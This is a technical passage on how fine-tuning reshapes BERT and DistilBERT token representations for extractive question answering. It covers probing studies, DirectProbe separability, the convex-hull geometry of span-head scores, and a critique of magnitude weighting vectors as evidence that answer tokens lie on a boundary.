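Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD 1.1 (F1 89.2), on MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), and on dependency parsing (finding the grammatical links between words). The SQuAD model stayed close to the pretrained one through layer 7 and then diverged sharply. The parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. The MNLI model changed least, and its similarity to the pretrained model was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer.

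These curves come from single Wikipedia sentences, which contain no question and therefore no answer. The steep departure after layer 7 shows that question-answering training also rearranges the token vectors of ordinary text, rather than only moving answer tokens away from the others.

In the upper layers, the fine-tuned model's representations were much less similar to the pretrained model's for SQuAD questions with their passages than for Wikipedia sentences. The researchers describe this as a difference between familiar and unfamiliar domains, but SQuAD's passages also come from Wikipedia, so subject matter is very unlikely to be the reason. The presence of a question is a more likely reason, and SQuAD questions without their passages showed a similar trend. It would have been useful to test passages without their questions too.

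A large change does not necessarily affect the answer, so Merchant and colleagues also measured performance in two experiments. In the first, they froze the lower layers at their pretrained values and fine-tuned the rest. F1 on SQuAD fell clearly when three or fewer layers could change. In the second, they removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the remaining ones. About five layers were enough to come close to the full model's F1.

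Together, these results show that question answering isn't tied to particular layers. If the lower eight layers are frozen, the upper four can learn the task. If the model has only the lower five, they can learn it too, although they hardly change when the full model is fine-tuned. The layer at which start tokens become separable in BERT-base therefore depends on that model and its training, and needn't be the same in DistilBERT, which has six layers.

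### What stays readable and what improves

The changes in the upper layers erase little of what pretraining put there. Merchant and colleagues trained probes for eight linguistic properties on the pretrained and the fine-tuned models. After SQuAD training, the largest loss was 2.90 points of F1, for semantic roles (who did what to whom). Scores fell by 2.49 points for dependencies and 1.52 for parts of speech, and the other five changed by less than a point. Repeated fine-tuning runs differ by about 0.7 points, so only the three largest losses clearly exceed the noise. For comparison, probes on the vectors that enter the first layer scored 13.57 points lower on semantic roles. Van Aken and colleagues also found that fine-tuning barely affected their probe results for entities, shared reference and relations.

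In *A Pairwise Probe for Understanding BERT Fine-Tuning on Machine Reading Comprehension*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2020) compared BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia pages, to see what improved. Most of their tests need no trained probe. For example, when a query began with "when", they checked whether the vector for "when" was closer to the vector for the answer than to those for other words in the paragraph. They ran similar tests on synonyms, on abbreviations and their full forms, and on pronouns and the entities they refer to.

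In the first five layers, the two models performed almost identically on everything. In the later layers, the fine-tuned model was better at matching question words with answers and pronouns with entities, but no better at matching synonyms or abbreviations. This result is more specific than a similarity score because it shows that tokens move closer together when the question relates them.

In a fifth test, on finding the answer's boundaries, the fine-tuned model again did better after layer 5. This test is the most direct evidence in these comparisons on start and end tokens, but the researchers describe it in only a few words. It used scores for each position and 10,000 training examples, so it apparently involved a trained probe. The researchers also cut each passage down to the sentence containing the answer, which makes the boundaries easier to find than in a whole passage.

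### Later evidence on the upper layers

One of the better-supported findings about fine-tuning is that its changes are concentrated near the output. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) reports this for BERT and for XLNet, another pretrained transformer. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured the change in 15 models and found that it grew towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary training runs. In BERT-base, the last layer accounted for 41% of the total change across the seven depths Billa sampled.

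One possible reason is that training makes larger updates to the layers nearest the loss. Billa tested this by rescaling every layer's update to the same size relative to its weights. In BERT-base, the change still grew towards the output, about as steeply as before or more so. In Pythia-160m, a model that generates text, the slope disappeared for ordinary next-word training. So update size does not fully explain the slope in BERT. Some of it may be accumulation, since each layer receives vectors that all the layers below have already altered.

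None of Billa's training tasks was question answering, and the measurements average the vectors of all tokens in a text. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (Nadipalli, 2025) also uses averages, and reports a marked drop in similarity beyond BERT's tenth layer on three classification tasks. A large movement of one start token's vector would barely change an average over 120 tokens.

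Fine-tuning can also change vectors in ways that matter even when they remain very similar to the originals. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that the cosine between pretrained and fine-tuned vectors stayed above 0.960 throughout training. It also reports that the vectors' sparse features (the few components, out of thousands, that are active in each vector) differed substantially, most of all in deeper layers. Two vectors of length 28 with a cosine of 0.96 lie about 8 apart, and a distance of 3.3 was enough to decide between "eight" and "four" in the earlier example.

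Layers can also change a lot without being the ones the answer depends on most. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four text-generating models on SQuAD and other tasks. The vectors changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The researchers then masked the answer in the passage and estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the resulting change in output. The most important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that had changed most.

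In some fine-tuned encoders, the last layers do very little. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to classify reviews and then removed its top four layers. Without further training, accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.5%. ELECTRA, an encoder trained to detect replaced words instead of filling in missing ones, did extremely poorly after almost any such cut. Phang and colleagues studied only the token used for classification, so their results don't show whether a span head could locate the answer using vectors from several layers below the top.

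### Measuring clusters and gaps with DirectProbe

None of these similarity scores tells us whether a hyperplane can separate one kind of token from another. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DirectProbe*, introduced a method that does. It takes labelled vectors from many texts and proceeds as follows:

1. Treat every vector as a cluster of its own.
2. Find the two clusters with the same label whose centres are closest, and merge them if the convex hull of the result doesn't overlap the hull of any cluster with a different label.
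3. Repeat until no further merger is possible.

The method tests whether two hulls overlap by searching for a direction w and a number b such that w · x + b is at least 1 for every point x in one cluster and at most −1 for every point in the other. If such a w and b exist, a hyperplane separates the clusters and the hulls do not overlap. The method then finds the separating hyperplane with the widest gap and records that width as the distance between the clusters.

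If the number of clusters equals the number of labels, a hyperplane can separate any two labels. This separation holds across texts, but only for the vectors used to find the clusters. It may also mean little when there are many dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate almost any two groups with a combined total of at most 768 points, even if the labels are random.

In *DirectProbe*, fine-tuning widened the smallest gap between labels in BERT-base's last layer on all five tasks. The gap grew from 0.30 to 0.77 for parts of speech and from 0.33 to 2.69 for the function of prepositions. Layer normalisation keeps vectors near a common length, so the gaps are unlikely to have grown simply because all the vectors scaled up together.

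In a second, more detailed study, *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) fine-tuned five sizes of BERT on five tasks, none of which is question answering. The tasks were to label parts of speech, grammatical links, the roles of prepositions and the functions of prepositions, and to sort questions into 50 types. The table shows four of these tasks for BERT-tiny, which has two layers and 128 numbers per token. Accuracy is that of a small neural network trained on the last layer's vectors.

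| Task | Labels | Clusters before | Clusters after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 17 | 3,936 | 20 | 90.76 | 91.67 |
| Grammatical links | 46 | 653 | 46 | 86.74 | 89.04 |
| Preposition function | 40 | 402 | 40 | 74.14 | 74.40 |
| Question type | 50 | 399 | 51 | 68.12 | 84.04 |

Fine-tuning made the geometry far simpler, though parts of speech and question types still fell just short of full linear separability. Gains in accuracy had little relation to the drop in the number of clusters. For parts of speech, the number of clusters fell by 99% but accuracy rose by less than a point, because the probe could already handle the complicated arrangement before fine-tuning.

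In BERT-base, labels were separable before fine-tuning on every task except question type. This is unsurprising for prepositions, because the training data has 4,282 of them across 40 functions, or about 214 tokens for an average pair of labels, and so few are easy to separate. Separability is more informative for parts of speech, where an average pair has nearly 2,000 tokens. Fine-tuning still moved the labels apart, and their centres moved in different directions. But the original arrangement partly survived, since the distances between labels in the upper layers kept a correlation above 0.5 with those before fine-tuning.

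Fine-tuning also made the distances between labels in the training data a less reliable guide to those in the test data. Zhou and Srikumar measured the correlation between the two sets of distances. For preposition function in BERT-small, a four-layer model, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.44, and accuracy fell from 86.26 to 85.08. They suggest that the divergence may explain the drop in accuracy. The evidence for this is thin, because accuracy fell in only one of 25 combinations of model and task, and the drop amounts to about five of the 457 test prepositions. In BERT-base, the correlation for preposition role fell to 0.52, yet accuracy rose by more than six points.

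### From word classes to start and end

Some of this should carry over to question answering. The span head uses the same start vector for every passage, so training should tend to move start tokens in a common direction and widen the gap to other tokens. The other tokens all share the label "not the start", which may draw them together. For example, when Zhou and Srikumar trained BERT-base on parts of speech, which puts all prepositions in one class, the gaps between the 40 preposition functions shrank for every label, and accuracy on them fell from 87.75 to 83.24. A similar effect could explain why most clusters dissolve in the last layer of van Aken and colleagues' SQuAD model.

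Whether a token is the start of an answer depends on the question. "Detention" is the start token for a question about common punishments and an ordinary token for a question about which countries use it. The preposition "in", by contrast, has the same function in a given sentence whatever the question, and pretrained vectors already reflect that function. Fine-tuning has no existing cluster of start tokens to tighten, because nothing in pretraining would group "detention", "gravity" and "eight" together. The network has to compare the passage with the question each time and then give the start tokens' vectors something in common.

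The pressure to form a single cluster is also weaker. A preposition classifier has to score tokens from different sentences on a comparable scale, but the span head doesn't have to do this. The start token of one passage could lie among the ordinary tokens of another, and the model could still answer both questions correctly.

DirectProbe could test this on start tokens pooled from many passages, before and after fine-tuning. SQuAD's training set has 87,599 start tokens among roughly ten million tokens, far too many for 768 dimensions to guarantee a separation. The test would also need passages the model had not seen in training, because training and test geometry differed so much in Zhou and Srikumar's experiments.

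## What the span head requires of the last layer

Some facts about where start and end tokens lie follow from the formulas for the span head, the loss and layer normalisation, so they can be known without measuring a model. An observation about these tokens is evidence of what a model has learned only if it goes beyond what the formulas guarantee for any model, including an untrained one.

### The top-scoring token is always a corner

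The start score w_s · h_i is a linear function of the hidden vector. Suppose token k's vector is a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors, with weights a_i that are never negative and add up to 1. Its score is then the same average of their scores:

w_s · h_k = a_1 (w_s · h_1) + a_2 (w_s · h_2) + …

If token k's vector is a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors, its start score is the same weighted average of their start scores, so at least one other token scores as high as k or higher. The vectors that aren't weighted averages of the others are the corners of the convex hull, so a token with the single highest start score must be a corner, whatever w_s is. The same holds for end scores.

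For example, in the five tokens "the SQuAD dataset which is", the answer is "SQuAD dataset". If each token had two numbers instead of 768, with w_s = (1, 0) and w_e = (0, 1), its start score would be the first number and its end score the second.

| Token | Vector | Start probability | End probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| SQuAD | (2.0, 0.5) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| dataset | (0.6, 1.9) | 0.14 | 0.53 |
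| which | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| is | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.14 |

"SQuAD" has the highest start score and "dataset" has the highest end score. Any start-score cutoff between 0.6 and 2.0 gives a line that separates "SQuAD" from the other four tokens.

The token "which" lies inside the convex hull of the other four. Its vector is about 0.57 times that of "the", plus 0.13 times that of "SQuAD", plus 0.30 times that of "is". No choice of w_s can score it above all the others, so its start probability stays below one half. If "which" were the true start, −log p_start could never fall below 0.69, however long training went on.

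The tokens "the" and "is" are also corners, although neither begins or ends the answer. With w_s = (−1, 0), "is" would rank first. Any token the model ranks first must be a corner, whether or not it is correct, but being a corner does not guarantee that a token ranks first.

The one exception arises because the start can't come after the end, so the chosen start may not have the highest start score of all the tokens. In that case, it is only certain to be a corner of the convex hull of the tokens up to the chosen end.

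Bunch, Kline and colleagues (2021), in *Weighting vectors for machine learning*, reported that start and end tokens lie on a boundary in DistilBERT's last layer. If "boundary" meant a corner of the hull, the finding would follow from the model's success at the task.

### Words that a model can never choose

The same argument applies to models that generate text, where the points are the output vectors of the vocabulary words and the direction is the hidden vector, which changes with the context. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved that a word whose vector lies inside the hull of the others can never be the most probable next word.

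They used an approximate test to look for such words in small recurrent language models. In a model with 50 numbers per word, the 500 interior words with the highest peak probabilities had an average peak of 0.004%, compared with 44.3% for the top 500 words that the test didn't classify as interior. With 200 numbers per word, the figures were 0.113% and 99.0%.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced the approximate test with an exact one. For each word, they searched for a hidden vector that would give it the highest score. When the search failed, they used linear programming to prove that no such vector existed. They found no unchoosable words in seven widely used language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Of 143 translation models, 13 had unchoosable words, mostly rare fragments and stray characters.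 They expect no unchoosable words among 10,000 words with random vectors of more than about 30 dimensions. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports none in two other transformers.

The BERT result concerns the output layer that predicts missing words, where the vocabulary's vectors are fixed after training. In a span head, w_s is fixed instead and the points change with every input, so a passage token can be an interior point for one question and a corner for the next. Interior points are rare in high dimensions in both cases.

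### How the loss moves start and end apart

The loss formula also shows which way training pushes each token. Let p_i be the start probability of token i, and let y_i be 1 for the true start and 0 for every other token. The start part of the loss is −log p_start(a), where a is the true start. Its derivative with respect to token i's start score is p_i − y_i, and a change in h_i alters that score in proportion to w_s. So, by the chain rule,

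gradient of the start loss with respect to h_i = (p_i − y_i) w_s

Training moves against the gradient. It pushes the true start along w_s with strength 1 − p_a, and every other token back along w_s with strength p_i. With end probabilities q_i, and z_i equal to 1 for the true end and 0 otherwise, the combined push is

push on h_i = (y_i − p_i) w_s + (z_i − q_i) w_e

apart from a positive factor common to all tokens.

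In the five-token example, the push on "SQuAD" is (0.43, −0.13) and the push on "dataset" is (−0.14, 0.47). For the other three tokens, both coordinates of the push are between −0.14 and −0.08. "SQuAD" and "dataset" therefore move away from the other three tokens in different directions.

The sum of the start and end scores is 2.5 for both answer tokens and at most 0.7 for the rest, so the direction w_s + w_e separates the answer tokens from the other tokens. The start score minus the end score is 1.5 for the start token, "SQuAD", and −1.3 for the end token, "dataset", with the other tokens in between, so the direction w_s − w_e distinguishes the start from the end. For a one-word answer such as "detention", the same token is pushed along both w_s and w_e, so it moves along a mixture of the two.

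The start pushes in one input always add up to zero along w_s. Early in training, when each of 120 tokens has a start probability of about 1/120, the forward push on the true start is 119 times as strong as the backward push on any other token. If the vectors were free to move, the true start would move forward much farther than any other token would move back. The pushes weaken as the probabilities approach their targets, but they never reach zero.

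They also act only within the plane that w_s and w_e span. The loss does not directly reward a token's vector for differing from the others in the remaining 766 dimensions.

Hidden vectors aren't free to move, however. Training changes the weights of the layers, which all tokens of all passages share, so a change that helps one start token also shifts others. The start vector changes too. Its push is

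push on w_s = h_a − (p_1 h_1 + … + p_n h_n)

which moves it towards the true start's vector and away from the average token, weighted by start probability.

*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) proves that gradient descent on the vector that scores tokens in attention converges in direction to one that separates the selected tokens from the others by the widest margin. This suggests that a span head trained on fixed token vectors would behave similarly, since it also scores tokens with a learned vector and a softmax. The theorem is only a guide, though, because the span head's loss is different and fine-tuning also changes the token vectors.

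### How many splits 768 dimensions allow

Separating a start token from the rest of its passage is unremarkable in a space with as many dimensions as BERT's. This follows from a theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965, which counts the ways hyperplanes can split a set of points into two groups.

The theorem assumes general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on a line or four in a plane. Random points satisfy this with certainty for practical purposes. For n such points in D dimensions, the number of possible splits is

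2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, D)]

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Every existing split survives the addition. If its hyperplane can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, and the split counts twice. Orhan treats hyperplanes through the origin. Letting them lie anywhere is equivalent to adding one dimension, an adjustment that *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) also makes.

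A straight line can split four points in a plane in 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible ways. For "the", "SQuAD", "is" and "which", the two splits it cannot make are those that put "which" alone on one side or the other.

When n is at most D + 1, the sum includes every term and comes to 2^n, so every split is possible. In 768 dimensions, that covers up to 769 points. SQuAD training commonly caps inputs at 384 tokens, well below this limit, so separability within a passage doesn't require training. Even if the 384 vectors were random, one hyperplane could separate the start token from the rest, and another could separate the tokens at even positions from those at odd positions.

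Real token vectors aren't random. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out that data concentrated on low-dimensional structures usually isn't in general position, and prove that this reduces the number of possible splits. In Cover's theorem, most splits become impossible once there are more than twice as many points as dimensions. In Häberle and Bölcskei's extension, the limit is twice the smallest dimension that any component of the data spans. If a token cloud occupied only 50 dimensions, many splits of its 120 tokens would be impossible.

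Pooling passages changes the count much more. With 1,538 points, from about 13 typical inputs, only half of all splits remain possible. With 10,000 points, from about 83 inputs, that share falls below one in 10^1,800.

Start tokens are easier to separate than that last figure suggests, though, because they make up less than 1% of all tokens. Most of the splits the figure covers are close to half and half, and these are harder to separate than lopsided ones. A hyperplane that separates the start tokens of 83 passages might therefore exist by chance.

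### Why every BERT token is a corner

For a single token, the number of dimensions hardly matters in BERT and DistilBERT, because layer normalisation makes every distinct token a corner. The proof is short. Let z_i be token i's normalised vector before the learned factors and offsets apply. Each z_i has a squared length of 768. For any two tokens,

z_i · z_i − z_i · z_j = ½ |z_i − z_j|²

The right-hand side is positive unless the two vectors are identical. So z_i, used as a scoring direction, gives token i a higher score than every other token.

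The learned factors g and offsets b then turn z_i into h_i = g × z_i + b, coordinate by coordinate. If no factor is zero, dividing each coordinate of z_i by its factor gives a direction that picks out h_i in the same way. In *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) formally state, as a known property, that the resulting vectors lie on an ellipsoid.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean, which removes one of the 768 dimensions, so all outputs lie in a flat slice of 767 dimensions (Riechers, 2024, *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*). Losing this dimension lowers the largest number of points that hyperplanes can split in every possible way from 769 to 768. *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention* (2024) gives a formula for the slice.

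The other refinement is that implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which leaves the points slightly inside the ellipsoid. With PyTorch's default of 0.00001, a vector whose variance was 1 ends up about five parts in a million shorter than it would otherwise be. This difference could matter only for two tokens whose normalised vectors point within about 0.2 degrees of each other.

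Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, trained a four-layer language model on Wikipedia with only eight numbers per token and without the step that scales vectors to the same length. When they ran it on SQuAD passages, between 32% and 51% of the vectors entering each attention layer lay inside the convex hull of the others, so attention could never give them the highest score. With the scaling step, none lay inside the hull.

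Brody and colleagues expect the scaling step to matter less in larger models, because in many dimensions a point seldom falls inside the convex hull of the others. This agrees with Cover's count, by which 120 points in general position in 768 dimensions are all corners of their convex hull, with or without normalisation.

Most newer transformers normalise elsewhere. In Pre-LN, each layer normalises the inputs to attention and to the feed-forward step, then adds their outputs to an unnormalised vector. The vectors after a layer can have very different lengths, and a short one could lie inside the hull of longer ones. Peri-LN, which Kan and colleagues list for the open models OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, also normalises each step's output before adding it. Each added vector then lies on an ellipsoid, but their sum may not.

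Transformers of these kinds usually normalise the vectors once more just before the output layer. A span head placed after this step would again read points on an ellipsoid, even though the vectors between earlier layers aren't on one. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard method is now RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. RMSNorm still gives all vectors the same length before the learned factors are applied, so every distinct token is still a corner. Some recent designs reviewed in the paper replace normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately. This keeps the points inside a box but doesn't give them equal lengths, so distinct tokens are no longer guaranteed to be corners.

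### Margins and a common threshold

Even a wide gap between one token and the rest doesn't show that the model has picked out the answer, because a wide gap is easy to find when the direction can differ for each token. Suppose 120 random vectors have the length that normalisation gives, about 27.7. Along the direction of any one of them, that vector lies at 27.7 and the other 119 lie around 0, the nearest typically at about 2.6, so the gap is about 25. Real token vectors resemble each other more, so their gaps are smaller.

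The span head uses the same direction, w_s, to score every token as a possible start, so the important quantity is the margin along w_s, the true start's score minus the score of its best rival. In the five-token example, the start margin is 1.4 and the end margin is 1.3. For an input of 120 tokens, a start probability of 0.99 requires a margin of about 4.6 if only one rival has an appreciable score, and about 9.4 if all 119 others tie. Random vectors wouldn't produce large margins along the same w_s in passage after passage.

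Large margins don't imply that a single cutoff on the start score works for all passages. Suppose the true start and its best rival score 5 and 3 in one passage, and 2 and 0 in another. The model ranks the right token first both times, with a margin of 2. But a single cutoff would have to be below 2 to accept the second passage's true start and above 3 to reject the first passage's rival, which is impossible.

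The loss does not prevent this, because it depends only on differences between scores within a passage. The separation condition for attention in *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (2024) likewise compares a selected token only with other tokens in the same input.

Unanswerable questions don't require scores to have a common level across passages either. The abstention threshold applies to the difference between the best span's score and the CLS score, so any amount added to all scores in a passage cancels out.

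A different direction might still separate the start tokens in the example. Suppose some other coordinate equals 3 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second. Subtracting it from the start score gives 2 for both true starts and 0 for both rivals, so a threshold of 1 separates them in both passages. BERT's layers may or may not have learned such a direction, and the span head would perform equally well without one.

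## The weighting vector, and the finding that start and end tokens lie on a boundary

For each token in DistilBERT, Bunch and colleagues compute a number from the distances between token vectors, without using the start vector w_s or the end vector w_e. In the last layer, the answer's start and end tokens have some of the highest values in their input, and the researchers conclude that these tokens lie on a boundary. But the number tends to be high at the edge of a cloud of points only under conditions that a passage's tokens probably don't meet.

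### From distances to weights

The number comes from the theory of magnitude, which counts points while accounting for how close together they are. Solow and Polasky used such a count in 1994 to measure the "effective number of species" in an ecosystem, where two nearly identical species should count as little more than one. Tom Leinster's *The magnitude of metric spaces* (2010) developed the general theory.

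The calculation first turns the distance d between every two points into a similarity:

ζ(i, j) = exp(−t × d(x_i, x_j))

A point's similarity to itself is 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as distance grows. The scale t controls how fast it falls. The weights w_1 to w_n are the numbers that satisfy, for every point i,

ζ(i, 1) w_1 + … + ζ(i, n) w_n = 1

So at each point, its own weight and the weights of all the others, each multiplied by its similarity, must add up to exactly 1. In matrix form, w = ζ⁻¹1, where the last symbol is a column of ones. Leinster proved that there is always exactly one solution for distinct points in Euclidean space. The list w is the weighting vector, and the sum of its entries is the magnitude. (These weights are unrelated to the learned weights in w_s and w_e.)

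Points that are close together relative to the scale share their weight. *The geometry of magnitude for finite metric spaces* (Devriendt, 2025) gives an example with two points that are 2 apart and a third that is 100 from both. At t = 0.001, the weights are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.52. They add up to 1.05, so the three points count as about one. At t = 0.1, the weights are 0.55, 0.55 and 1.00, and the points count as about two. At t = 10, each weight is practically 1.

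The next table shows how weight depends on position in two small clouds.

| Points | Scale t | Weight of each outer point | Weight of the middle point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 on a line | 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 0, 1 and 2 on a line | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Corners and centre of a unit square | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Corners and centre of a unit square | approaching 0 | 0.32 | −0.26 |

The outer points always have more weight, and the difference is greatest at small t. In the square, the centre's weight becomes negative. At t = 1, the centre has a similarity of 0.49 to each corner, so the four corners contribute about 0.99, and the centre's weight is the 0.01 that brings the total to 1. At t = 0.9, the corners contribute 1.02, so the centre's weight is −0.02. In general, a point has a negative weight when the other points contribute more than 1 at its position. Leinster showed that this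 can't happen on a line, where all weights are positive.

Bunch, Dickinson and colleagues (2020), in *Practical applications of metric space magnitude and weighting vectors*, wrote that nobody knew what the sign of a weight meant. More recent work on small t gives a partial answer. Roff and Willerton (2026), in *The microscopic weighting on a metric space*, proved that the weights of any finite set in Euclidean space settle to fixed values as t approaches 0. Of all the weights that add up to 1, these limiting values give the largest possible value of

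sum over all i and j of w_i × w_j × d(x_i, x_j)

This sum is high when the weight is spread over points far apart. For the square and its centre, it is 0.77 if all five points have equal weights and 0.85 if the four corners share the weight equally. With the limiting weights in the table it reaches 0.89, because a negative weight at the centre allows more weight at the corners. So at small t, points far from most of the others get high weights, and points surrounded by the others get negative weights.

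### Why weight gathers at edges

Suppose that points fill an interval of length L so densely that we can treat them as continuous, and let t be 1. The exact solution is half a unit of weight per unit of length, plus an extra half unit at each end. At a position x, the weight spread along the interval contributes

1 − ½ exp(−x) − ½ exp(−(L − x))

The two terms are subtracted because the interval is finite, so a point near an end has neighbours on only one side. The half units at the ends add back exactly these amounts, so the total is 1 everywhere.

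Bunch and colleagues give an informal argument for the same pattern that uses the Fourier transform. Multiplying weights by similarities and adding them up blurs the weights, much as a camera out of focus blurs an image. The Fourier transform turns this blurring into multiplication, which division can undo. In one dimension, the result is

weight = ½ (f − f″)

where f is 1 inside the interval and 0 outside, and f″ is its second derivative. Wherever f is constant, f″ is zero and the weight is ½. The only other contribution comes from the two ends, where f jumps. (The argument requires the blurred total to be 0 outside the interval, which the definition of the weights doesn't. This changes the form of the contribution at the ends but not its location.)

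A theorem by Mark Meckes extends this to solid regions in any odd number of dimensions. According to the theorem, if such a region has a weighting, the weighting is uniform in the interior and the rest of it lies on the boundary. Bunch and colleagues, who cite the theorem as a personal communication from September 2020, report that the pattern also seems to hold in even dimensions in their numerical tests.

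They also connect the weights to support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the surface with the widest gap. The training points nearest the surface, called support vectors, determine where it goes. Their version has only one class, and training chooses numbers u_1 to u_n so that ζu falls short of a given constant as little as possible. The weighting vector, suitably scaled, leaves no shortfall, so it is an optimal solution. They picture the missing second class as a ring of points around the cloud whose radius grows to infinity. In this picture, the points with high weights are the support vectors facing the ring.

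This connection is weaker than it looks, because the problem has many other optimal solutions. For example, if the constant is 1, giving every point the value 1 also leaves no shortfall, since each point's similarity to itself is 1 and the other similarities are positive. That solution treats edge and interior points alike. Even if the connection held, the surface would separate the cloud from the empty space around it, not the answer from the other tokens.

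For large t there is a simpler approximation. Bunch and colleagues prove that a point's weight then approaches

1 / (sum of its similarities to all points, including itself)

The sum estimates the cloud's density around the point, so the weight is roughly the inverse of local density. For the points 0, 1 and 2 at t = 3, the approximation gives 0.950 for the ends and 0.909 for the middle, while the true weights are 0.953 and 0.905. The proof requires t times the smallest distance between two points to exceed the logarithm of n − 1. For one test set of 10,000 points, t would have had to be about 58,000, but the researchers found the approximation reasonable at t = 50.

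A point with low density around it isn't necessarily at an edge. Take seven points on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5, 9.8, 9.9 and 10. At t = 1, the isolated middle point has a weight of 0.98 and each end point has a weight of 0.52. At t = 0.01, the middle point's weight is 0.02 and the end points' weights are 0.50. Changing t can therefore reverse which points have the larger weights.

### Whether a passage has enough tokens to show an edge

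The edge arguments depend on treating a cloud as a sample from a solid region. Bunch and colleagues include this condition when they say that the weighting vector detects the boundary of a "densely, uniformly sampled" data set. Their illustrations use large random samples in two or three dimensions, which clearly meet the condition.

A passage and its question have around 120 tokens, each a vector in 768 dimensions. Placing one point near each corner of a 768-dimensional cube would take 2^768 points, or about 10^231. The token vectors can't fill a region of the full space, because 120 points always fit in a flat slice of 119 dimensions.

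Being on the boundary can't distinguish the answer's start and end tokens from the others if nearly all the tokens are on it. Fewer tokens would be on the boundary if the vectors lay close to a low-dimensional structure, but that structure would need to have very few dimensions. In two dimensions, an 11 by 11 grid has 40 of its 121 points on the boundary. In three dimensions, a 5 by 5 by 5 grid has 98 of its 125 points there. In five dimensions, a grid with three points per side already takes 243 points, and only one is in the interior.

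Layer normalisation causes a separate difficulty for Meckes's theorem because it places the token vectors on an ellipsoid, a surface with no interior. For a piece of such a surface, the theorem's uniform part is empty and the boundary is the entire piece, so the theorem gives no reason to expect higher weights for some tokens than for others. A surface can still have an edge, as a sheet of paper does. Bunch and colleagues show a sample from a Möbius strip in three dimensions in which the points near the edge have higher weights than the rest. But this, too, depends on dense sampling.

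The tokens also aren't spread evenly through the space. Van Aken and colleagues saw BERT's tokens cluster by topic in early layers and by sentence in later ones. Tokens in a tight cluster split weight among themselves, wherever the cluster lies.

Distances also tend to become similar in high dimensions. Huntsman, Thomas and Ukawu (2026), in *Scalably computing metric magnitude*, show this for points drawn from a standard normal distribution in m dimensions. The distance between two such points is close to √(2(m − 1)), or about 39 for m = 768, with a standard deviation of about 1. If all the distances in a cloud were equal, all the weights would be equal too. So when the distances are nearly equal, a ranking by weight reflects small differences in distance.

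To a first approximation, that ranking is then the same as a ranking by average distance to the other tokens. Average distance is in turn closely related to an even simpler quantity. If m is the mean of all the token vectors,

average over j of |h_i − h_j|² = |h_i − m|² + average over j of |h_j − m|²

The last term is the same for every token, so the tokens with the largest average squared distance to the others are exactly those farthest from the mean. Anyone who finds that answer tokens have high weights should therefore check whether those tokens are also far from the mean.

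*Peel neighborhoods* (Huntsman, 2026) gives an example with data of similar dimension. It uses the "peel" of a cloud, a relative of the limiting weights at t = 0 in which no weight may be negative. Huntsman removed the points with positive weight from each class of handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images, then repeated this on the remaining points. The first layers consisted of outliers and the last ones of typical digits, with between 37 and 59 layers per digit. This supports reading the weights as a measure of how unusual a point is, even when there is no visible edge. The paper also shows that having a high weight is different from being a corner of the convex hull. The peel contains only corners, but not all of them. In one example with 4,782 points in the plane, it had 10 of the hull's 20 corners.

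### The measurement in DistilBERT

Bunch and colleagues used a DistilBERT model fine-tuned for extractive question answering and computed a separate weighting vector for each input at each layer. In the example they print, the question is what a good example of a question answering dataset is. The passage explains extractive question answering and names the SQuAD dataset as an example. In the last layer, the tokens at the beginning and end of "SQuAD dataset" have the highest weights.

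They then took 1,000 random question-passage pairs from SQuAD 2.0 and set t to 0.01. In the last layer, the start and end tokens each ranked on average at the 96th percentile of the weights in their input. In an input of 150 tokens, about six others would rank higher. The printed example, where the answer tokens rank first, is therefore better than average.

A token picked at random would average the 50th percentile, so the difference from chance is very large. Layer normalisation doesn't guarantee this difference, since being a corner of the convex hull doesn't determine how a token ranks by weight.

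Bunch and colleagues don't give the spread, so an average of 96 could come from very different patterns. The start token might be near the 96th percentile in every passage, or it might be at about 99.5 in nine passages out of ten and at about 65 in the tenth. The second pattern would fit a model that isolates the answer only when it answers correctly.

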